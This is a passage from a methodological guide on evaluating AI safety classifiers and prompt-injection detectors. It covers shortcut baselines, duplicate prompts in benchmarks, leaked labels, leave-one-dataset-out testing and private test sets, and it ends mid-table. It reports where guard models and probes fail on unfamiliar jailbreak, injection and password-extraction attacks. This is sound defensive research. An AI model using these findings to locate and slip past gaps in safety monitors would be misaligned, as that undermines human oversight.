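Word counts look at one clue at a time. A shallow baseline, which is a classifier too simple to judge content, can combine many weak clues into a single score. Three are worth training, each on one part of the dataset and tested on another:

- A bag-of-words model sees which words a prompt contains but not their order. The usual version gives each word a TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the prompt and rare elsewhere, and fits a logistic regression to the values.
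- A length-only model sees the number of characters or words.
- A first-few-words model sees the first three to five words and nothing after them.

Ideally, the length-only model does no better than chance, with an AUC close to 0.5. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested the public sample of LinuxArena, which holds records of AI agents working on live software systems. They compared 176 attacks with 400 honest runs, and the average length of the agent's commands alone gave an AUC of 0.910, because attacks tended to have shorter commands.

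The model trained on only the first few words of each prompt detects templates. In WildGuard's training set, it could learn that prompts starting with "How do I" tend to be safe and prompts starting with "Create a script" tend to be harmful, without seeing the request itself.

The bag-of-words score is harder to interpret, since some of it will come from words like "ransomware". *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats such a model's score as a lower bound on how much wording alone reveals. The model's weights are often more informative than its score. In *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in PDF files, a word-based model scored perfectly on held-out files, and its high-weight words included leftovers from the software that generated the files. The baseline can also flag individual prompts. *SEA-Guard* (2026) used a bag-of-words model to find synthetic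 training samples whose labels it could predict with confidence, which made up about 13% of the samples.

A high baseline score shows that a classifier could pass the test without judging content, but not that any given classifier does so. For example, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined the chat part of MSSBench, where a model must decide whether a request is safe in the situation shown in a photograph. The unsafe photographs happened to be larger, so a rule that called every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right 82.3% of the time. The rule beat four of the seven commercial models tested and tied with two.

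Barrios and Barrios built a corrected version of 88 safe-unsafe pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance. The two models that had tied with the rule on the original test scored almost the same on the corrected version. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8% on both, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 79.2% to 79.5%. The models were evidently doing something better than judging by size, but the original test could not show this.

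Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, reached a similar conclusion for sentence pairs. They took examples that shallow models had got right and edited the context so that the correct label changed. On SNLI they tested six label changes, one for each ordered pair of labels. A full model trained on the flawed data was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the changes and on 42% for the sixth. They call shallow baselines "agnostic warning signs", and sometimes the warning is justified. According to *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUC of several probes for harmful prompts fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 once vocabulary cues were removed. That is much worse than guessing, and means the probes ranked most pairs of harmful and harmless prompts the wrong way round.

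A low baseline score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of misleading clues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a model that was given the hypothesis and a single word of the premise. It solved 15% of the "hard" SNLI examples, which hypothesis-only models get wrong by definition. Clues can also cancel out across sources. If harmful prompts are shorter than harmless ones in one source and longer in another, a length-only model trained on both may score close to chance, while a large classifier that can tell the sources apart can use length in each. Running the baselines separately on each source reveals these clues.

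The choice of metric and split also matters. In AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of the 731 steps taken by AI agents are unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that labelling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836 and a balanced accuracy of 50%, so F1 is a poor choice for a baseline. On a related dataset, AgentDojo-Traj, they tested a lookup table that stored the most common label for each software tool. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same domains, and 0.495 when a whole domain was left out of training.

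### Near-duplicates and templates

Exact copies are easy to find, but finding lightly edited copies requires a measure of similarity. The measure that requires the least computation is the share of words or word sequences that two prompts have in common. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled prompts from seven public sources and used this measure to remove near-duplicates, so that variants of one attack template would not dominate. But as the fake reviews for a hotel and a café showed, two prompts from the same template can have too few words in common to be flagged as near-duplicates.

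An embedding model comes closer to comparing meaning. It turns each prompt into a vector, and prompts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when they point the same way. The procedure is to embed all prompts, compare every pair (134,940 pairs for 520 prompts), link the pairs above a threshold and treat each linked group as a cluster. The number of clusters, counting each unlinked prompt as one, is a better guide to how many different requests the dataset contains than the number of prompts. Copies also make error bars narrower than they should be.

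Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, ran such a comparison on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that many later benchmarks build on. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-identical partner at a similarity of 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. HarmBench had much less duplication. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% in a matched GSM8K sample.

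The comparison with GSM8K is probably a little unfair. A maths problem usually describes a situation over several sentences, whereas an AdvBench prompt is a short command, and short commands with the same sentence pattern will have similar embeddings even if one concerns identity theft and the other explosives. The figure at 0.85 therefore includes repeated phrasing as well as repeated requests. Shared phrasing is less likely to explain the figures at 0.95 and 0.99.

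Golchin and Wetter also counted the most frequent words and phrases in the two datasets combined. Overtly alarming ones dominated, such as "steal sensitive information" and "commit identity theft". Some consisted entirely of innocent words, like "without getting caught". Removing such phrases greatly changed the results of the models they tested. They argue that even minimally capable attackers rarely write like this. The counts show that the datasets are repetitive, but not how people with bad intentions write, because the comparison includes no prompts from such people. Some users presumably make no effort to hide what they want.

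No similarity threshold suits every dataset, because scores depend on the embedding model and the length of the prompts. It is safer to take, say, 30 pairs from each band of similarity (0.75 to 0.80, 0.80 to 0.85 and so on), judge by hand whether the two prompts ask for the same thing, and set the threshold where most of them do. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the share of true duplicates among pairs of programming problems rose from near zero at the low end of similarity to between 60% and 85% above 0.8, so even there many pairs were false alarms. A reference set also helps, as GSM8K did for Golchin and Wetter.

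The same procedure can detect contamination, the presence of test prompts or close copies of them in a classifier's training data. *TAP* (2026) compared 2,851 training prompts with 144 test prompts from HarmBench. A check on the first 60 characters found no overlap, but embeddings identified two test prompts (1.4%) with a similarity above 0.90 to a training prompt, and the authors read both. For 78.5% of the test prompts, the closest training prompt scored below 0.65. *TAP* notes that its model may still have benefited from patterns that run through HarmBench as a whole. *StepGuard* (2026) reports a similar check on a guard for AI agents, in which at least 99.7% of the instructions in each test set scored below 0.90. It also gives the average similarity between each training example and its nearest neighbour in the training set, which provides a baseline for comparison.

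Embeddings are poor at separating requests with opposite purposes. A request to write a phishing email and a request to recognise one are likely to have similar embeddings. The minimal rewrites in POLY-GUARD should produce many such pairs, which improve a dataset. Someone therefore needs to read any cluster that contains both labels to tell deliberate contrasts from labelling mistakes. Linking also puts A, B and C in one cluster if A resembles B and B resembles C, even when A and C have little in common, so the largest clusters are worth reading too.

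The opposite failure occurs when prompts share a template but cover very different topics. Prompts that begin "Write a tutorial on how to", for example, can have very different embeddings. Two checks reveal such templates. One counts how often each four-word opening appears in each class. If the 20 most common openings cover half of the harmful prompts and a tenth of the benign ones, the dataset has a template problem, even if its embeddings are diverse. The other check replaces names, numbers and nouns with a blank and counts how often each resulting skeleton recurs.

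### Leaked labels

Label leakage means that something in a prompt or its formatting reveals the label without any judgement of the content. Formatting is the easiest to check. You can count how many harmful and how many benign prompts have each feature that might differ (tags, brackets, line breaks, capital letters, placeholders), then calculate z the same way as for words.

In AgentDojo-Traj, a tag reading "INFORMATION" surrounds text that came from outside the system. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found the tag in the records of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones, so a rule that looks only for the tag flags every unsafe step and 37% of the safe ones. When they also required the tool's name to begin with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete", the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 89.4%. As with "ransomware", part of this accuracy is legitimate, because a guard should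 be more careful with text from outside the system.

Some labels leak through information outside the prompt. In AgentHarm-Traj, the subset that a step came from determines all 731 labels. This is harmless as long as the guard has no access to the subset and cannot infer it from style. Correcting one leak may leave another. After Barrios and Barrios corrected for image size, a model given only the image file's properties still had an AUC of 0.60.

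A label can also leak when it is copied from the generating instruction and nobody judges the prompt itself. The generator may have written something harmless under the label "harmful". To find out how often this happened, people have to relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. A reasonable procedure is to draw a few hundred prompts, with fixed numbers from each source and class, remove the labels, source names and any telltale formatting, and shuffle them. At least two people who had no part in making the dataset then label the prompts under the dataset's stated policy. With 200 prompts and 10% disagreement, the margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points.

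If the labels came from the instruction, the annotators will call many "harmful" prompts harmless, most of them from one generator, but few "harmless" prompts harmful. A second group can label the same prompts with the formatting left in, to test the effect of markers. If this group agrees with the dataset much more often than the first, the labels depended on the marker. If both groups agree with the dataset equally well, the labels are sound, although a classifier could still use the marker as a shortcut.

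Circular labelling, where the labels come from a model related to the one under test, is the hardest problem to notice because it produces such good scores. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) takes its ground-truth harm labels from IBM's Granite Guardian. These labels may be adequate for the paper's own purpose, but anyone who used them to score Granite Guardian would be measuring the model's agreement with itself. *PolyGuard* (2025) has a milder form of the problem. It used GPT-4o to label two multilingual test sets twice, once with the instructions of the guard model Llama Guard 3 and once with those of its rival Aegis. Each guard model may have an advantage on the labels that follow its own instructions, but having both sets of labels makes the difference visible.

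The distortion can be large. Suppose a labelling model is wrong on 10% of prompts, and classifier A has learned to copy it perfectly. A scores 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time. Classifier B is right 92% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the labelling model's. B matches the label when both are right (0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8%) or both are wrong (0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8%), so it scores 83.6%, more than 16 points below A, despite being more accurate. Relabelling exposes this if one looks only at the prompts whose labels the annotators changed. Assuming the annotators are right, B agrees with them on about 92% of those prompts and A on none.

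*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, advises against using the same models to create and validate labels. The seven models it evaluates are different from the four that helped label it. Readers can check for this overlap only if a dataset records where each label came from. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which combines seven existing benchmarks, records the source of every item.

Published audits of safety labels are scarce. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports some label noise in existing benchmarks, found using a system of language models that debate each case with policy documents at hand. Like GPT-4's review of the WildGuard test set, an audit that relies on a model misses the mistakes that the model shares with the dataset. Having people check a random sample avoids this. Even a little noise can matter. *Data filtering methods for training language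 models* (2026) cites an average of 3.4% wrong labels in ten popular test sets from other fields, where correcting labels was enough to change the ranking of models.

Five reviewers checked all of *ATBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of AI agents' actions, by hand and changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts. They also made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the type of harm. The reviewers were on the team that built the benchmark, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from outsiders.

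In a relabelling audit, annotators must also judge the same thing that the original labels were meant to record. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people judged whether 1,050 exchanges were harmful, counting the response as well as the prompt. Their verdicts matched the existing prompt labels in only 61% and 57% of cases. Most of the prompt labels could still be correct, because a harmful prompt often gets a harmless answer.

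Disagreement between annotators limits what such an audit can find. If two annotators disagree on 15% of prompts, a 15% disagreement with the dataset's labels is not evidence that those labels are worse than the annotators' own.

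## Holding out whole datasets during training and testing

Word counts and shallow baselines reveal which clues a dataset contains. To find out whether a classifier depends on them, someone has to test it on prompts where the clues are missing. Anyone who trains a classifier on a benchmark pooled from many sources has a cheap way to do this, which is to train on all the sources except one and test on the one left out. (Finished classifiers with unknown training data need a different approach.)

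Developers more often shuffle all the prompts together and set some aside at random for testing. The training and test sets then both contain prompts from every source, so clues to a prompt's source are as useful to the classifier in testing as in training. If one source contains only harmful prompts and another only benign ones, the classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source.

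Fomin's collection, for example, has 105,034 prompts from 18 datasets, and 61% of the prompts come from datasets with only one label. A classifier could score well on it by recognising each prompt's dataset and using no other information. The published counts imply that it would be right on 90% of the prompts if it always gave the dataset's more common label, compared with 53% for calling everything benign. If it used the dataset's share of malicious prompts as its score, its AUC would be about 0.97. Fomin's actual probe, trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC of 0.996 on a random split. Someone who saw only that result could not rule out that most of it came from recognising datasets.

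Some of the sources are easy to recognise. Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password, supplies about 10,000 prompts, all malicious. Each comes with the same system prompt, which gives the password as "LIGHTHOUSE". A classifier trained on some of these prompts can catch the rest from the system prompt alone.

The simple classifier identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Fomin also looked for signs that the safety probe uses the same information, by finding the 16 directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space that best separate the datasets. These directions account for 9.2% of the norm of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. This suggests some overlap but does not prove that the probe relies on the source. If a dataset contains only email attacks, features that identify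 the dataset will be hard to separate, in any representation, from features that identify email attacks.

### Four ways to split a pooled benchmark

| Protocol | What the training data still contain | What a good score is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | Other prompts from the same dataset, possibly near-copies | Success on more prompts from the same collection |
| Official test split | Other prompts from the same dataset, divided by its publisher | Success on more prompts from the same publisher |
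| Leave-one-dataset-out | Other datasets, often with the same kinds of attack | Success on a new source of familiar attacks |
| Leave-one-category-out | Only other kinds of attack | Success on an unfamiliar kind of attack |

In random cross-validation, the developer shuffles the prompts and divides them into, for example, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, refine this method by grouping prompts that share at least about 80% of their five-character sequences and putting each group into a single part. This stops a classifier from scoring well by remembering a lightly edited copy, but it can still score well by learning a writing style shared by thousands of different prompts.

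An official test split makes results from different papers comparable because everybody tests on the same prompts. But the test prompts usually come from the same generator, template or group of annotators as the training prompts, so a classifier can score well by learning artefacts that both sets share. On SNLI's official test set, a model that saw only one sentence from each pair still scored 67%.

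Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes more work. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a post from the security company where Fomin works, describes the basic loop. With some precautions added, the procedure is:

1. Merge datasets that share a template or many of their prompts. Fomin merged Gandalf, a set of 114 password attacks, into Mosscap because both have the same system prompt. That left 17 datasets to hold out.
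2. Cap the number of prompts per dataset, so that the largest do not dominate training.
3. Choose a dataset d and set aside all of its prompts.
4. Train a new classifier on everything else. Any scaling of the inputs, choice of settings or choice of threshold must also use only the remaining data.
5. Score the prompts in d. Record the detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold and, if d contains both classes, the AUC.
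6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every other dataset.
7. Run ordinary cross-validation with the same prompts and the same type of classifier, and compare the results dataset by dataset.

Holding out each of K datasets in turn requires training K classifiers. Training takes minutes for each of Fomin's probes, but fine-tuning a guard model 17 times could take more compute than is practical.

Leave-one-category-out testing uses the same loop but removes every dataset of a given kind at once, such as all the jailbreaks. Fomin tried this as well, with the Llama probe:

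| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar activations in Llama. When Fomin left out only one of them, the probe could still learn from the other, but leaving out both removed that help. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, training on other datasets in the same category seems to have helped little. The probe did 9.9 points better on LLMail, a dataset of attacks in emails, when Fomin left out the other injection datasets as well.

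*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similar experiment, which holds out one type of jailbreak at a time. Detection was nearly perfect for types that closely resembled others in the training data. It fell most for "Ethical Appeal", the type least like the others. Whether a held-out type counts as new therefore depends on how finely jailbreaks are divided into types.

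### How far the scores fell

Fomin ran random cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing with probes on four language models.

| Model | AUC, random cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the AUCs listed for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The four probes score about the same under random cross-validation, but Gemma and the smaller Qwen differ by 9 points when whole datasets are held out. Even the lower scores are probably slightly too high, because Fomin used accuracy on the held-out datasets to choose which layer of each model to read. On Llama, that accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the settings tried.

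The results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. For six datasets, Fomin also tested the Llama probe on the official test split after training it on prompts from the same source.

| Dataset | Prompts | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Injections and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
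| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Business emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Injections and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Injections and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so differences of a point or two mean little. Deepset's official test split has only 116 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way. The gaps for Jayavibhav, Mosscap, Qualifire and Enron are much too large for sampling differences to explain.

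The gap between random cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing also appears in datasets that contain both classes, so single-label datasets, where recognising the source helps most, do not cause the whole problem. Fomin measured the gap on five mixed datasets, after excluding BIPIA, a set of injections that is 95% malicious. The weighted gap was 12.5 points of accuracy, and the gaps for individual datasets ranged from 3.4 to 22.2 points. The 8.4-point gap for Llama is in AUC, so it is not directly comparable with the 12.5-point figure.

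The failures also differ by model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, in which malicious instructions arrive through a software tool's output. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. In random cross-validation, the two probes' AUCs differed by only 0.002.

### Which features lose their weight

To look for shortcuts inside the classifier, Fomin trained a second probe on features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a separate network that converts activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as role play or explosives. The probe gives each feature a weight, and features with positive weights count as evidence of malice.

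If a feature's weight depends on one dataset, it should shrink when that dataset is missing from training. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j(−d) its weight in a probe trained without dataset d. The retention of the feature is its lowest ratio across the datasets:

r_j = min over d of w_j(−d) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.8 without AdvBench, 1.9 without Qualifire and 0.3 without Mosscap. The ratios to the full weight are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.15, so the retention is 0.15, the lowest of the three. If the weight without Mosscap were −0.4, the retention would be −0.2, and the feature would have switched from evidence of malice to evidence of harmlessness.

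Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) are shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. These shares depend on the chosen cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. It also depends on the number of features included. With the cut-off at 0.5, the share is 25% for the top 20 and 43% for the top 200.

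Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts as in benign ones, so they would have looked like good evidence to someone who only counted how often each feature appears with each label. One of these six kept 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was held out. Holding out a dataset can therefore show whether an association holds in one source or in many, which word counts don't show unless someone repeats the count for each source.

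A feature can also have low retention for a legitimate reason, however. Six of the 14 shortcuts trace back to Mosscap, which is almost the only source of password-extraction attacks in the collection. A feature that detects requests for a password would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though those requests are what make the prompts malicious. The measure cannot distinguish such a feature from one that recognises the shared system prompt.

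Fomin also removed the identified shortcuts from the Llama probe and retested it. The mean AUC over the datasets with both classes barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, though AUC rose by 0.028 on Deepset and fell by 0.024 on Jayavibhav. Other features evidently carried much the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap. The removal experiment used a different classifier from the one that reads the raw activations, whose AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

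### Reading the gap

A classifier can do badly on a left-out dataset without having learned any shortcut. The dataset may contain the only examples of some attack, which leaves none for training. Its publisher may also define "malicious" differently. Deepset's positive examples, for instance, include prompts about political bias, which a classifier trained on the other datasets may have little reason to flag. The gap combines these effects with the effect of shortcuts, so it is a poor measure of shortcuts alone. It is still useful for judging whether a score will hold on a new source, which could bring all of these problems.

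A small gap is also ambiguous. SafeGuard's prompts may simply be easy, or another dataset in the collection may resemble SafeGuard closely enough to take its place in training. Fomin looked for exact duplicates across datasets and found a rate of 10.5%, all benign prompts, so copied attacks do not explain a small gap. But datasets can share a style without sharing prompts. WildGuardMix and Granite Guardian's training data drew on the same ten types of harmless prompt, so holding out one dataset would leave that influence in the other.

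The choice of threshold can also lower the score. For the Llama probe, the threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 on Deepset and BIPIA but 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Using 0.5 everywhere lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by less than one point on Jayavibhav, so the threshold does not explain the 25-point gap on Jayavibhav. Recalibrating might help a good deal on BIPIA, but it requires labelled prompts from the new source, and a company with plenty of those would have less need for this kind of test.

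### Averages that mislead

Fomin's headline AUCs pool the scores of all the left-out prompts and measure how often a malicious prompt outranks a benign one. However, those scores come from 17 differently trained classifiers, so a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

Suppose the first classifier scores its malicious test prompt 0.9 and its benign one 0.6, while the second scores its malicious prompt 0.4 and its benign one 0.1. Each ranks its own pair correctly, so each has an AUC of 1. Pooling the scores gives four pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt. Three are ranked correctly, but the second classifier's malicious prompt (0.4) ranks below the first one's benign prompt (0.6), so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

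David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, provide evidence that this matters. They repeated the protocol on a larger collection of 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, testing five probe designs on Llama-3.1-8B. For a probe that combines tokens by attention, the mean of the separate AUCs was 0.918, but the pooled AUC was 0.810. This probe ranked first of the five by mean AUC but third by pooled AUC. Some of Fomin's 8.4 points may likewise come from pooling scores that are not comparable. Pooling is partly fair, since a company may also have to apply one threshold to all its sources, but the company would be using one classifier, not 17.

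Averaging the separate AUCs avoids the problem but discards 22 of the 29 datasets, because they contain only one class and AUC requires both. For those 22, an experimenter can measure only the detection rate or the false-positive rate at some threshold, and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect detection rate on every malicious dataset.

Something like this may have happened with InjecAgent, where the Llama probe had a 98.9% detection rate. None of the five benign datasets in Fomin's original collection consisted of conversations in which an assistant uses tools. David and colleagues included two that do. With each dataset left out in turn, their linear probe caught all the InjecAgent attacks, but it also flagged 92.7% of the harmless tool requests in one of the new datasets and 99.6% of the harmless conversations in the other. The probe was probably reacting more to the format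 of tool use than to the attacks.

AUC is also a poor guide to how a classifier performs under the strict false-positive limits that working systems need. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in random cross-validation. On the seven held-out datasets that contain both classes, it caught 38.9% on average, even with the threshold reset for each dataset. Two of the seven, both nearly all malicious, lower the average. One of them, AgentDojo, has only about 50 benign prompts, too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate. Without those two, the average is 53.8%, but the results range so widely, from 14.4% on Qualifire to 93.5% on SafeGuard, that the five separate figures are more informative than any average of them.

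### Results from other groups

David and colleagues all work at Zenity, so their study is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. Three other groups have tested detectors in a similar way.

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compares two kinds of safety probe across seven benchmarks and nine language models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, holding out one benchmark at a time. One kind fits a dividing line between safe and unsafe prompts in each layer, and the other uses only the average activations of each class. When training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks, the fitted probes did better, with an average AUC of 0.954 compared with 0.911. On the hardest of the held-out benchmarks, however, the probes based on class averages separated the prompts more reliably. The probe that scores higher on familiar sources may therefore be the worse choice for a new one.

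In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on eleven datasets, some about general safety and some about regulatory compliance. The detector is a very simple probe that compares a prompt's activations with the difference between the average safe and the average unsafe example. Its mean AUC was 0.849 when they calibrated it on the test dataset and 0.728 when they calibrated it on the other ten. It fell to about chance when they withheld all the safety datasets (0.55) or all the compliance datasets (0.48). This is a much worse result than Fomin's for leaving out a category, but safety and compliance also differ more than two kinds of attack do.

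Sadhu and colleagues gave a bag-of-words model the same test, and its mean AUC on the left-out datasets was also 0.728. Some word statistics evidently carry over from one dataset to another. Some of those words may be sound evidence, and others may reflect habits that dataset authors share, so a classifier can do fairly well on a left-out dataset without judging content. The shallow baselines from the previous section are worth running under this protocol too, so that a classifier is credited only with its improvement over them.

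Goehausen and Sousa's checks on their company's detector include leave-one-dataset-out testing with 16 public benchmarks. In ordinary cross-validation, the detector's F1 was between 98.5% and 98.7% in every fold. Labelling every prompt an attack would give an F1 of 84.4%, because about 73% of the prompts are attacks. When each benchmark was left out of training in turn, the detector scored well below average on ILION-bench, which has an unusual role-playing structure. The average excludes benchmarks with only one class, for which the score is undefined.

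### Public datasets and real traffic

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a classifier trained on some research datasets performs on another. The held-out dataset is new to the classifier, but it may still resemble the training data, because benchmark authors read each other's papers and often use the same few language models to write prompts. Fomin acknowledges that the result could be too pessimistic or too optimistic if the datasets are unlike production traffic. The Enron emails, for example, are real, but people wrote them to colleagues, years before anyone could send a prompt to a chatbot.

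One public dataset also cannot substitute for another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ranked finished injection detectors on BIPIA and on AgentDojo and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau = 0.01).

Among public datasets, held-out collections of prompts that people typed for their own purposes come closest to real traffic. ToxicChat, one of the eleven datasets that Sadhu and colleagues used, is such a collection. Their probe had an AUC of 0.846 on ToxicChat when calibrated on ToxicChat itself and 0.706 when calibrated on the other ten datasets, only slightly better than the bag-of-words model's 0.674. However, ToxicChat's users were trying out a public demo, so their requests will differ from those of a bank's customers, for example.

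## Testing finished classifiers on newly written prompts

Someone who uses a finished guard model cannot leave a dataset out of its training, and often cannot find out which datasets went into it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, for example, reports more than 1.19 million training samples, but its section on data collection does not mention checking them for public test prompts. If the training data contained such prompts, part of the model's benchmark score could come from memorisation.

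Documentation sometimes shows that a classifier was trained on a benchmark. The security company Protect AI offers a widely used prompt-injection detector with 184 million parameters. Its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* names seven of the detector's 22 training datasets, including part of a copy of XSTest and a public collection of jailbreaks by a user called jackhhao. Anyone who scores the detector on either dataset is testing it partly on its own training data. The 15 unnamed datasets may contain other benchmarks, so the card cannot rule out further contamination.

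Instead of holding out data, a buyer can write new prompts after the developer has released the model and keep them private. These prompts cannot be in the training data because they did not exist when the model was trained. However, they can differ from a public benchmark in many other ways, and any of these differences can change the score.

### How to write a private test set

Before writing prompts, testers should write a policy stating which requests the classifier should flag, and compare it with the policy in the classifier's documentation. A shop may want to catch customers who falsely claim a bereavement to get a late refund, but a general guard model probably has no category for this. Such prompts are worth testing, but testers should report the results in a separate column.

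The new set should match the public one in its share of harmful prompts, its topics and the length of its prompts. A simple way to do this is to take a sample of the public set and write a new prompt for each one, on the same topic and with the same label. The types of attack should also match, since a classifier may be good at catching role play but often miss requests presented as research.

Several people should write the prompts, because a single author has habits of phrasing and favourite tricks. Recording who wrote each prompt lets testers score the classifier separately on each author's prompts. If a classifier catches 80% of one person's harmful prompts and 30% of another's, its overall rate depends mostly on how many each of them wrote.

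As in a relabelling audit, at least two people other than the writer should label the prompts, without seeing the writer's labels or the classifier's verdicts. Someone who sets out to write a harmful prompt will tend to think it is harmful, even if a stranger would read it as an ordinary question. Prompts the labellers disagree on can form a "disputed" group with its own score.

With 135 harmful prompts, the margin of error for a detection rate near 50% is about eight percentage points. About 400 prompts would reduce it to five. The test set needs a similar number of benign prompts, because with only ten, a single false alarm changes the false-positive rate by ten points.

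Finally, the testers can publish some of the prompts so that others can check the labels, and keep the rest for later versions of the classifier. Sending a prompt to a hosted service gives the vendor a copy, so the testers should not send the current version any prompts they are saving for a later one.

### Young's comparison of public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared how ten guard models from Meta, Google, IBM and others performed on public and newly written prompts. The public prompts came from JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks (jackhhao's and TrustAIRLab) and OpenAssistant, a dataset of ordinary conversations. Young wrote the 145 new prompts, more than half of which present a request as academic research or corporate business.

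Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that guard models should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, rather than on overall accuracy, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely.

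A small drop is a poor reason to choose a classifier, though, because random guessing would score 50% on both sets and show no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B misjudged 34% of the benign prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. Some of its errors came from answering prompts as a chatbot would instead of classifying them. It did this in 11.1% of its responses, for instance by writing a fake news article on request. Young also reports that Granite-Guardian let 12.5% of harmful prompts through and correctly flagged 49.9%, so more than a third of its answers to harmful prompts must have counted as neither.

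### Counting only the harmful prompts

Of the 145 new prompts, 135 (93%) are harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. Many guard models pass nearly all benign prompts and miss many harmful ones, so their accuracy falls as the share of harmful prompts rises, even if their error rates on harmful and benign prompts stay the same.

The published figures make it possible to estimate detection rates for the two sets separately. Take Llama-Guard-3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%:

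1. An accuracy of 24.8% on 145 new prompts means 36 correct answers.
2. If the model allowed all ten benign prompts, the other 26 correct answers were harmful prompts that it flagged. Its detection rate on the new set was 26/135, or 19%.
3. Over both sets it flagged 21.8% of 935 harmful prompts, or 204. Subtracting the 26 leaves 178 of the 800 public ones, or 22%.

Accuracy fell by 26 points, but detection fell by only 3, well within the margin of error. Even if the model had behaved identically on both sets, its accuracy would have fallen to about 27% because the new set has so few benign prompts.

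Young's comparison of public and new prompts lists nine of the ten models. The tenth, a community version of Llama Guard, caught 4.5% of all harmful prompts, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
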